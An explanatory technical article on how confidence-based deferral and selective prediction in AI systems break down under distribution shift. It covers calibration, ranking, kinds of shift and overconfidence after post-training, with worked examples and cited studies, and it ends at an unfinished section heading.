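# Failure of confidence-based deferral under distribution shift

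## What is confidence-based deferral, and what counts as distribution shift?

Confidence-based deferral is a way to use an AI system that is often but not always right. The system gives each answer a confidence score, which is meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it declines to answer or passes the case to a stronger model or a person. People choose the threshold using data they already have.

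Suppose developers test a question-answering system on a few thousand questions about encyclopedia articles and set the threshold at the score above which few enough answers are wrong. Later, users start asking about news articles. The model and threshold haven't changed, but the model now makes far more mistakes. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this situation in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. It gave the expected answer to 80.95% of new SQuAD questions, but only 40.45% of the questions in NewsQA, a comparable collection about news stories. A threshold can still catch the extra mistakes if the model's scores drop enough to put those mistakes below it, but in this experiment the scores fell too little.

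### The rule, and where the score comes from

Write $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $c(x)$ for the confidence score and $\tau$ for the threshold. The accept-or-defer rule is then

$$
\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \hat{y} & \text{if } c(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{defer} & \text{if } c(x) < \tau \end{cases}
$$

In selective prediction, "defer" means that the system abstains. Engineers working on character recognition studied this option in the 1950s, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. In a cascade, a small model answers first and defers low-confidence cases to a stronger model that uses more compute. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) examines the Gatekeeper cascade, which follows essentially the rule above, with the small model's highest probability as $c(x)$.

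A router decides earlier than a cascade, before any model has answered the query. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, define routing as a single decision that maps a query to one model from a pool. RouteLLM, for instance, estimates from the query the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. There is still a score and a threshold, but the score can't draw on an answer. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that a router also avoids the expense of running the small model on every query, including those a cascade would then escalate.

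The score itself can come from several places. The simplest is MaxProb, the probability that the model gives to its own top answer:

$$c_{\text{MaxProb}}(x) = \max_{y} f(y \mid x)$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the largest of these probabilities as a baseline confidence score. Entropy, $-\sum_y f(y \mid x)\log f(y \mid x)$, uses the whole distribution instead. It is low when the probability is concentrated on one answer and high when it is spread across many, so the confidence score is the negative entropy. A language model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so developers usually average the log-probabilities or entropies over the answer.

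Agreement does not require access to the model's probabilities. The system asks the model the same question $K$ times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measures the share of samples that give the most common answer. Free-text answers are harder to count because two samples can express the same meaning in different words. Semantic entropy therefore groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. Repeated sampling is expensive. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that a cascade that draws ten samples per query and escalates a tenth of the queries costs less than always calling the large model only if a large-model answer costs more than about eleven small-model answers.

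A much cheaper option is to ask the model for a percentage. The trouble is that the reply depends heavily on how one asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tried three formats on five Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and an offer to answer or pass under a scoring rule that penalised mistakes. The correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where a stable underlying confidence should have given something close to 1. With the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. (These models have at most seven billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.)

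Finally, developers can train a separate predictor of correctness on a record of the model's right and wrong answers. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Other predictors use the model's internal activations.

### Coverage, risk and ranking on ten answers

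Coverage and selective risk describe the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the first model answers itself. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The deferral rate is one minus coverage.

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(c(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P\big(\hat{y} \text{ is wrong} \mid c(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

The table below has ten made-up answers, six correct and four wrong, with three alternative confidence scores for each.

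| Answer | Correct? | Ordinary score | Inflated score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | yes | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | no | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 5 | yes | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 6 | yes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 7 | no | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 8 | yes | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 9 | no | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 10 | no | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

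With the ordinary score and a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts answers 1 to 6. Coverage is 60%, and one of the six is wrong, so the selective risk is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 makes the system accept nine answers, three of them wrong, which raises coverage to 90% and risk to 33%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve usually slopes upward, but not everywhere. In this example, a threshold of 0.90 accepts four answers, and the fourth is wrong, so the risk is 25%, higher than the 17% at 0.80.

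The curve is the natural way to compare two scores on the same model. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared MaxProb with a score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% with MaxProb and more than 20% with the other score.

A score is good here to the extent that it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. The six correct and four wrong answers in the table make 24 pairs, and the ordinary score ranks the correct answer higher in 20 of them, for an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

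Calibration is a different property. A score is calibrated if, among answers with a score of 0.7, about 70% are correct, and likewise for every other value. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by how many answers fall in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

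The last two columns of the table show that ranking quality and calibration can differ greatly. The inflated score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and a threshold of 0.94 accepts exactly the six correct answers. But the score averages 0.95, while only 60% of the answers are right. With bins a tenth wide, all ten answers fall in the top bin and the ECE is 0.35. A developer who read the score as a probability and accepted anything at least 90% likely to be right would accept all ten answers and get a risk of 40%.

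The flat score is the opposite case. It is 0.60 for every answer, and 60% of the answers are right, so its calibration error is zero. But it is useless for deferral, because any threshold accepts either every answer or none. Its AUROC is 0.5, since every pair is a tie and ties count as half.

Both cases occur in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classified handwritten digits, and the average MaxProb on the noise was 91%. That is far too high as a probability of being correct, since noise has no correct digit. But correctly classified digits tended to score even higher, and MaxProb separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to the flat score. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, calibration error was 0.037 for stated confidence (from the verbal labels) and 0.070 for agreement among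 samples. But stated confidence had only half the resolution, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence after calibration never rose above 0.5, so any threshold above 0.5 would have deferred every question.

Agreement is not always the better signal. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On mathematics, with eight samples per question, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.81 and agreement reached 0.79. The average of the two signals reached 0.84 with only two samples.

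Calibration doesn't matter for deferral if someone adjusts the threshold to fit the scores. The rule only compares each score with a threshold, so if the scores stretch or shrink without changing order, moving the threshold to match restores the same decisions. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore asked only that a confidence score rank coherently. But a deployed system uses a single threshold, which someone has to move when the scores change. AUROC and the area under the risk–coverage curve, the two most common summaries, combine results across all thresholds, so a score can keep its AUROC on new data even when the old threshold is no longer suitable.

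### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the source data, which developers used to fit the model or choose the threshold, and the target data, which the system receives in use. The source distribution over inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes which inputs occur and $p(y \mid x)$ describes the correct answer to each input. Either factor can be different in the target data.

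In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, but the right answer to a given input does not, so $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The move from encyclopedia to news is also roughly covariate shift, since the answer to a question about a passage doesn't depend on who published the passage. The same is roughly true of a tumour detector's move to a new hospital, which *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes in a benchmark of ten natural shifts.

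Corrupted inputs are a special case of covariate shift. When a traffic camera's lens wears out, the picture blurs, but the correct label for a car in it is still "car". Researchers like corruptions because they can adjust their strength. For example, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested confidence scores under 15 types of corruption at five intensities each.

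Under label shift, the frequency of the answers, $p(y)$, changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. The standard example is a disease that produces the same symptoms in an epidemic as in a quiet year, but affects more of the patients. This shift changes what a given input implies. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If a tenth of patients are sick, as in the quiet year, someone with the symptom has the disease with probability 47%. If half are sick, as in the epidemic, the probability is 89%. A score calibrated in the quiet year would therefore be much too low in the epidemic.

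Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers, $p(y \mid x)$, while the inputs may stay the same. For example, when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, a case description that used to qualify may no longer do so. Dive into Deep Learning also mentions the names of soft drinks, which differ across the United States, so the right translation of a word depends on where the reader lives. Concept shift is especially difficult for deferral because the confidence score depends only on the input and the model. If neither changes, the scores and the coverage stay the same even as answers become wrong.

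A shift can also introduce new classes. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts pictures into apes and bears, and show it a meerkat and a house number. It can only output "ape" or "bear", so every answer it gives is wrong and deferral is the only good outcome. An ape of an unfamiliar breed is a milder case, because "ape" is still correct. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, call new classes "label shift", though that term more often means the change in frequencies described above. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls new classes "semantic shift".

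The last kind is a changed mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Users rarely all switch to news on the same day, and Kamath and colleagues therefore modelled the target data as a blend,

$$p_{\text{test}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{source}} + (1 - \alpha)\, q_{\text{new}}$$

with $\alpha$ set to one half in their main experiments. With news as the new half, the accuracies above imply that their model would get about 61% of the questions right before any deferral, and the figure slides between 81% and 40% as $\alpha$ varies. The mix can also change without anything new arriving. A land-use classifier for satellite images in WILDS was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, with both regions in its training data. A customer who sends it more African images gets a worse classifier.

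These shifts don't necessarily reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues set aside several datasets, including one of Yelp reviews from different users and periods, because the shift in them reduced accuracy little or not at all. When accuracy does fall, it seldom falls to zero. The Wikipedia-trained model still answered two in five of the news questions correctly, so a system that deferred everything unfamiliar would have discarded those correct answers.

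## How does shift break a confidence threshold?

A confidence threshold can fail in three ways when the inputs change. The scores may keep their order but correspond to different accuracies, so that answers scored 0.8 go from being right 90% of the time to 60%, for example. The scores may stop ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Or the mix of traffic may change, which shifts coverage and selective risk even if the model is as accurate as before on each kind of case. These failures often occur together, but they need different repairs. For example, moving the threshold can compensate for a change in accuracy at each score, but it can't restore a lost ranking.

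### Changed meaning and lost order

Suppose that on the source data, answers with scores near 0.80 are right 90% of the time, answers near 0.90 are right 95% of the time, and answers near 0.95 are right 98% of the time. A developer who wants every accepted answer to be at least 90% likely to be right sets the threshold at 0.80. On harder questions, answers with those scores are right only 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. The scores still rank the answers correctly, but the threshold would have to rise to 0.95 to meet the developer's requirement. On easier questions, the 0.80 threshold is too high, and the system defers answers that it could safely have given.

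Language models seem to follow this pattern. Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered study of commercially available models. On average, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy. The gap was larger on hard tasks, while on the easiest tasks the models were underconfident. A developer who sets a threshold using easy questions should therefore expect it to let too many errors through on hard ones.

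A transferred threshold can also be far too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) took thresholds fitted on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and applied them to ARC, a set of science questions. With one model, the system answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was fitted on ARC itself. With a Qwen model, and again with a Gemma model, it answered none under the transferred thresholds. The shift in task was fairly mild, since both sets are multiple-choice.

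Lost order is worse, because no threshold then separates the good answers from the bad ones. To measure it, one has to allow for the fact that the model is also less accurate on the new data. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, do so by comparing the system with a perfect ranking of the same model's answers. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all cases, a perfect ranking achieves

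$$
\text{accuracy at coverage } c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}
$$

A model that is right on 80% of cases could answer 80% of them without error if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. This ceiling falls with accuracy, so the gap between it and the model's actual curve of accuracy against share of cases answered roughly measures how badly the scores rank the answers. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap grew as they corrupted photographs more severely. A tumour detector also fell short of its ceiling when they tested it on images from a different hospital system. In these experiments, the models made more mistakes and their scores became less reliable for identifying them.

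### Half the traffic becomes unfamiliar

In this example, a system accepts 70% of cases on its source data and is wrong on 5% of those it accepts. Half of its traffic then becomes unfamiliar. Its results on the familiar half stay the same, but it accepts 60% of the unfamiliar cases and is wrong on 30% of those. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a different system or shift in which only 10% of the unfamiliar cases pass the threshold and 3% of those are wrong. Each row describes 10,000 cases.

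| Traffic | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All familiar | 7,000 | 350 | 70% | 5% |
| Half unfamiliar; 60% of it passes, 30% wrong | 6,500 | 1,075 | 65% | 16.5% |
| Half unfamiliar; 10% of it passes, 3% wrong | 4,000 | 190 | 40% | 4.8% |

In the middle row, the number of wrong answers that reach users has tripled. Coverage has only fallen from 70% to 65%, so someone who watched coverage alone could mistake the change for an ordinary fluctuation. Even if the new cases make up a tenth of the traffic instead of half, coverage is 69% and the risk is already 7.2%.

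In general, let $\alpha$ be the familiar share of the traffic, $C_s$ and $R_s$ the coverage and risk on familiar cases, and $C_n$ and $R_n$ the same quantities on new ones. Then

$$
C = \alpha C_s + (1-\alpha) C_n, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha C_s R_s + (1-\alpha) C_n R_n}{C}
$$

Unfamiliar cases affect the risk only if the system accepts them. In the last row, it accepts just 500 of them and gets 15 wrong, which is why the risk looks so harmless. But the system now defers 6,000 cases instead of 3,000. This doubles the work if a team of reviewers handles the deferred cases, or the bill if a stronger model does. Many of the deferred answers may also have been correct. If the model is right on 60% of the 5,000 unfamiliar cases, it produces 3,000 correct answers, of which the system gives 485 and holds back 2,515.

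These figures alone don't show whether the scores now correspond to a different accuracy or no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. In the unfamiliar half of the middle row, the system accepts 3,000 of 5,000 cases and gets 900 of those wrong. If the model is wrong on 30% of all unfamiliar cases, the accepted answers are no better than the deferred ones, and the system might as well have picked them at random. If the model is wrong on half of all unfamiliar cases, the system accepts 2,100 of the 2,500 correct answers and only 900 of the 2,500 wrong ones, so the scores still rank the answers fairly well and a higher threshold would help. In that case, even a perfect ranking would let 500 wrong answers through, because the system accepts 3,000 answers and only 2,500 are right. The threshold therefore accounts for 500 of the 900 errors and the ranking for the other 400. To tell the two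 situations apart, someone has to check a sample of the deferred answers as well as the accepted ones.

### Good ranking within each group, poor ranking overall

Mixing two groups can also make a ranking unreliable even if it is good within each group, because the same score can correspond to different accuracy in each. In the made-up example below, familiar answers with a score of 0.6 are right far more often than unfamiliar ones with a score of 0.8.

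| Group | Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Familiar | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.8 | 60 | 18 | 30% |

Within each group, correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores, with an AUROC of 0.80 on the familiar cases and 0.74 on the unfamiliar ones. Across all 200 cases, the AUROC is 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A threshold of 0.7 accepts all the unfamiliar answers, half of which are wrong, and defers all the familiar ones, 86% of which are right.

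The reason is that AUROC compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, and the two can come from different groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of medical risk scores, writes out the resulting sum for two groups. With F for familiar and U for unfamiliar, it is

$$
\text{AUROC} = p_F n_F A_{FF} + p_U n_U A_{UU} + p_F n_U A_{FU} + p_U n_F A_{UF}
$$

where $p_F$ and $p_U$ are the shares of the correct answers that come from each group, $n_F$ and $n_U$ are the shares of the wrong answers, and $A_{FU}$ is the chance that a correct familiar answer scores above a wrong unfamiliar one. In the example, most of the correct answers are familiar and most of the wrong ones are unfamiliar, so $p_F n_U$ is 0.49. But $A_{FU}$ is zero, because every unfamiliar answer outscores every familiar one. Almost half of all the comparisons therefore go the wrong way, whatever happens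 inside the groups.

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct an extreme case in which a score ranks cases perfectly within each group but orders cases from different groups only by which groups they belong to. If half of the cases in each group are positive (correct answers, say) and group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the traffic, the overall AUROC is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sum_g q_g^2$, which is 0.75 for two equal groups and 0.55 for ten. A system whose traffic is spread over many kinds of task could therefore have a score that works well on each kind but is nearly useless with a single threshold for all of them.

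They also looked for milder versions of the problem in real scores by reanalysing 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four collections, with 35 uncertainty scores for each answer. For 66 of the 595 pairs of scores, one score had the higher AUROC on all four collections but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them. But for an image classifier on corrupted photographs, 15 comparisons had the same winner in each of four families of corruption, and no mixture of the four reversed any of them.

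The same arithmetic can make a score look better than it is. Suppose a score is always 0.9 on an easy group, where 90% of answers are right, and always 0.5 on a hard group of the same size, where 50% are right. The score can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, but its overall AUROC is 0.74. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns against pooled AUROC for this reason. Such a score still has some value for deferral, because a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 defers the hard group. It stops being useful when all the traffic comes from one group, because the threshold then accepts everything or nothing.

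### Why coverage is visible and risk is not

A system can compute its coverage from its own scores at any time. Computing selective risk requires knowing which accepted answers were wrong. In most deployments nobody checks this routinely, since the purpose of accepting an answer is to avoid checking it. When people handle the deferred cases, they produce correct answers for those cases, but selective risk doesn't include them.

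In general, the risk can't be inferred from the scores and the inputs. The symptom from the previous section, which appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, shows why. In a quiet year, 10% of patients are sick. A model that sees only the symptom and is calibrated for the quiet year gives patients without the symptom a 98% probability of being healthy, and patients with it a 53% probability. With a threshold of 0.9, the system clears the patients without the symptom and defers the others to a doctor. Coverage is 83%, and 2.4% of the cleared patients are sick.

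One month the share of patients with the symptom jumps from 17% to 45%, and coverage falls to 55%. The cause may be an epidemic that leaves half of the patients sick, which is label shift. In that case, 18% of the patients the system clears are sick. The cause may instead be that other clinics have started to refer people with the symptom, while the probability of sickness is unchanged both for patients with the symptom and for those without it. This is covariate shift, and the risk among cleared patients is still 2.4%. The inputs, scores and coverage are identical in the two cases, so distinguishing them requires information from outside the system.

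Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data without an assumption about the shift that is strong enough to determine the correct answers. Reweighting the source cases is enough if one knows that the shift is covariate shift and that the new inputs all fall within the range of the old ones. If one knows that it is label shift, a different reweighting works, and neither method is right for the other kind of shift. Estimates from unlabelled data can still be useful, and Garg and colleagues offer one that did well on many benchmarks, but any such estimate depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data can't confirm.

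### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large class of neural networks, confidence becomes high on inputs far enough from the training data. The problems above would matter less if confidence reliably collapsed on unfamiliar inputs, because the system would then defer too much but make few confident errors.

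A ReLU is a simple component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a ReLU network, layers of these components alternate with affine maps, which multiply their input by a matrix and add a constant. The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$
p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(x)}}
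$$

For a given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. While that pattern stays the same, the network is a single affine map, so the input space splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one affine map in each.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\beta$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and later come back to it. Since there are only finitely many of them, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, every logit is a straight-line function of $\beta$, and so is the difference between any two of them:

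$$
f_k(\beta x) - f_r(\beta x) = \beta\,(v_k - v_r)\cdot x + (a_k - a_r)
$$

Here $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the slope vector and the constant for class $k$ in that region. As $\beta$ grows, the logit of the class with the largest slope along the line increases linearly relative to every other logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same slope vector in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem holds for almost any direction, because two classes can tie for the steepest slope only in exceptional directions.

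With two classes, the top probability is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the logits. Suppose the logits far out along some line are $0.5\beta + 0.1$ and $0.1\beta - 0.1$, so $d = 0.4\beta + 0.2$.

| $\beta$ | Difference between logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 0.9997 |

Confidence is higher at $\beta = 20$ than at $\beta = 1$ because the network extends a trend from the edge of its data, not because the input makes the first class more plausible. Dividing the logits by a constant such as 2 or 4, a common way to soften overconfident scores, reduces their slope by that factor, but confidence still approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows.

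Hein and colleagues checked this on image classifiers by scaling up random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network that classified handwritten digits and 28.1 for one that classified house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images because their pixel values exceeded the allowed maximum. After the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% on at least 98.7% of the images for each of the four networks.

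Their measurements on ordinary foreign images are more relevant to deferral, and more mixed. The average confidence of a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, fell from 0.95 on photographs of that kind to 0.80 on house numbers. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers, and the network's answer to every one of those is wrong. A similar threshold for the digit classifier would have accepted only 12% of pictures of clothing.

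The theorem shows very little about ordinary unfamiliar text. It describes a limit in which the input grows without bound. Text can't approach that limit because a language model draws all its tokens, even those in an unusual legal question, from a fixed vocabulary and represents each with a fixed list of numbers.

Modern language models also have a different architecture, the transformer, which usually rescales its internal numbers to a standard size just before the output, a step called layer normalisation. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that this rescaling keeps the output within fixed bounds for every possible input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for idealised, infinitely wide networks with one such step anywhere.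 The logits of a transformer with this final step can't grow without limit, so the argument of Hein and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

Bounded logits still leave plenty of room for overconfidence, because with two classes a difference of 10 between the logits already gives a probability of 0.99995. A bounded output can also be wrong. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to continue simple mathematical functions from examples, and then tripled the range of the functions' coefficients. For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 0.62, while ordinary least squares remained exact with the same examples.

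There is also evidence that confidence often falls on natural unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The more the new inputs differed from the training data, the closer the outputs came to a constant. For a classifier, this constant was roughly the frequency of each class in the training data, which is the best prediction possible without seeing the input. They suggest that the network's weights respond to features of the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those features less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's built-in constants determine the output.

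The two results are compatible. Scaling up an input enlarges the signal inside the network, while an unfamiliar photograph of normal brightness tends to shrink it. The second case is more common in deferral and is probably the better guide. But Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to cause errors. The effect is also gradual, so a moderate shift may lower confidence only a little while accuracy drops a lot, as happened to the Wikipedia-trained model on news questions. And the constant output that the network falls back on has low confidence only if the classes are balanced. If 95% of the scans in the training data were healthy, a network that falls back on the class frequencies returns "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95, and the system accepts the answer.

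### Cues that held only in the source data

A model can be confident and wrong even on an input that looks ordinary. It learns whatever features predict the answer in its training data, and some of those features may be unrelated to the answer elsewhere. Researchers call these spurious correlations.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays, half of them from sick patients. Doctors treat the disease with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. The drain appears in 95% of the sick patients' images and 5% of the others. A faint shadow, a real sign of the disease, appears in 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, independently of the drain. The most accurate way to use these two cues is to follow the drain every time. The model's confidence should be 0.98 when the shadow agrees with the drain and 0.88 when it doesn't. These scores are perfectly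 calibrated for this hospital. With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts every case and is wrong on 5%.

At a second hospital, half of the patients have a drain, for reasons unrelated to the disease. The model still bases its answers on the drain, with the same two levels of confidence. The system therefore still accepts every case, but half of its answers are now wrong. When the drain and the shadow point to different answers, the model is right only 27% of the time, though its confidence is 0.88.

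Raising the threshold may not help people in this position. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that as a system abstained more, its average accuracy rose while its accuracy on the worst-off group could fall, especially when the data contained spurious correlations. This can happen when a spurious cue misleads the model about a group. The model makes its mistakes on that group with high confidence because the cue is strong. It gets a case right only when other evidence narrowly outweighs the cue, so its correct answers have low confidence, and a stricter threshold removes them first. The group may be too small in the source data to affect average accuracy, but a shift in the traffic can make it large.

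### Overconfidence after post-training

Training is another source of high confidence in language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

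Base models are often well calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The pretraining loss penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that follows. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a set of questions, and those answers are right 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from them would lower the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. The argument applies if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It also applies only to data like the training data, so it doesn't predict calibration under shift.

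A reward for correct answers creates no such pressure. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, point out that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model maximises it by putting all its probability on a single correct response. Spreading probability over several answers, as an uncertain model should, earns nothing. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence on problems from a mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They argue that this leads to confident errors under shift, because the model's probabilities change smoothly with the input and stay near 1 around the training problems, while the correct answer can change abruptly. The argument is plausible, but it covers only inputs close to the training problems, and the competition results don't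 test it directly.

Studies comparing base and post-trained models have found worse calibration after post-training. In over 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared both versions of six open models on MMLU. On average, post-training combined with the usual chat format raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and expected calibration error by 0.158. The error rose much less for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (from 0.057 to 0.109) than for the smallest Gemma 3 (from 0.062 to 0.421).

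Some of the excess confidence depends on whose answer the model is rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence to an answer that appeared as their own earlier reply than to the same answer in the user's message. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked for the confidence rating. A cascade that asks a model to rate its own answer uses the format that produces higher confidence.

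The type of post-training also affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), additional training on example answers restored good calibration in a Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but left its AUROC at about 0.81. So this kind of overconfidence seems to change how accurate answers with a given score are more than it changes how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, at least on tasks like those used in training.

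If that is right, a developer can allow for the overconfidence by setting the threshold higher. But the amount of overconfidence differs from task to task, as Michael and colleagues found for hard and easy ones, so under shift the correction for one task is wrong for the next. This problem is worse when most scores lie within a few hundredths of each other, because a 0.02 change in the average can then move much of the traffic across the threshold.

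Developers of deferral systems can't look up how a new model behaves in this respect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports covered dozens of benchmarks but not calibration.

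## How much does selective prediction lose on unfamiliar inputs?

When Kamath and colleagues made half of the test questions unfamiliar, the share of questions that their system could answer at 80% accuracy fell from 100% to 48%. About half of that loss was unavoidable because the model was less accurate on the unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect ranking of its answers would have let it answer only 75%. The rest came from confidence scores that ranked too many wrong answers above right ones.

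More recent experiments with satellite images and video suggest that the loss depends heavily on the kind of shift. Removing frames from videos did not change the error rate among accepted answers, but heavy cloud in satellite images left little information in the confidence scores that a threshold could use to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

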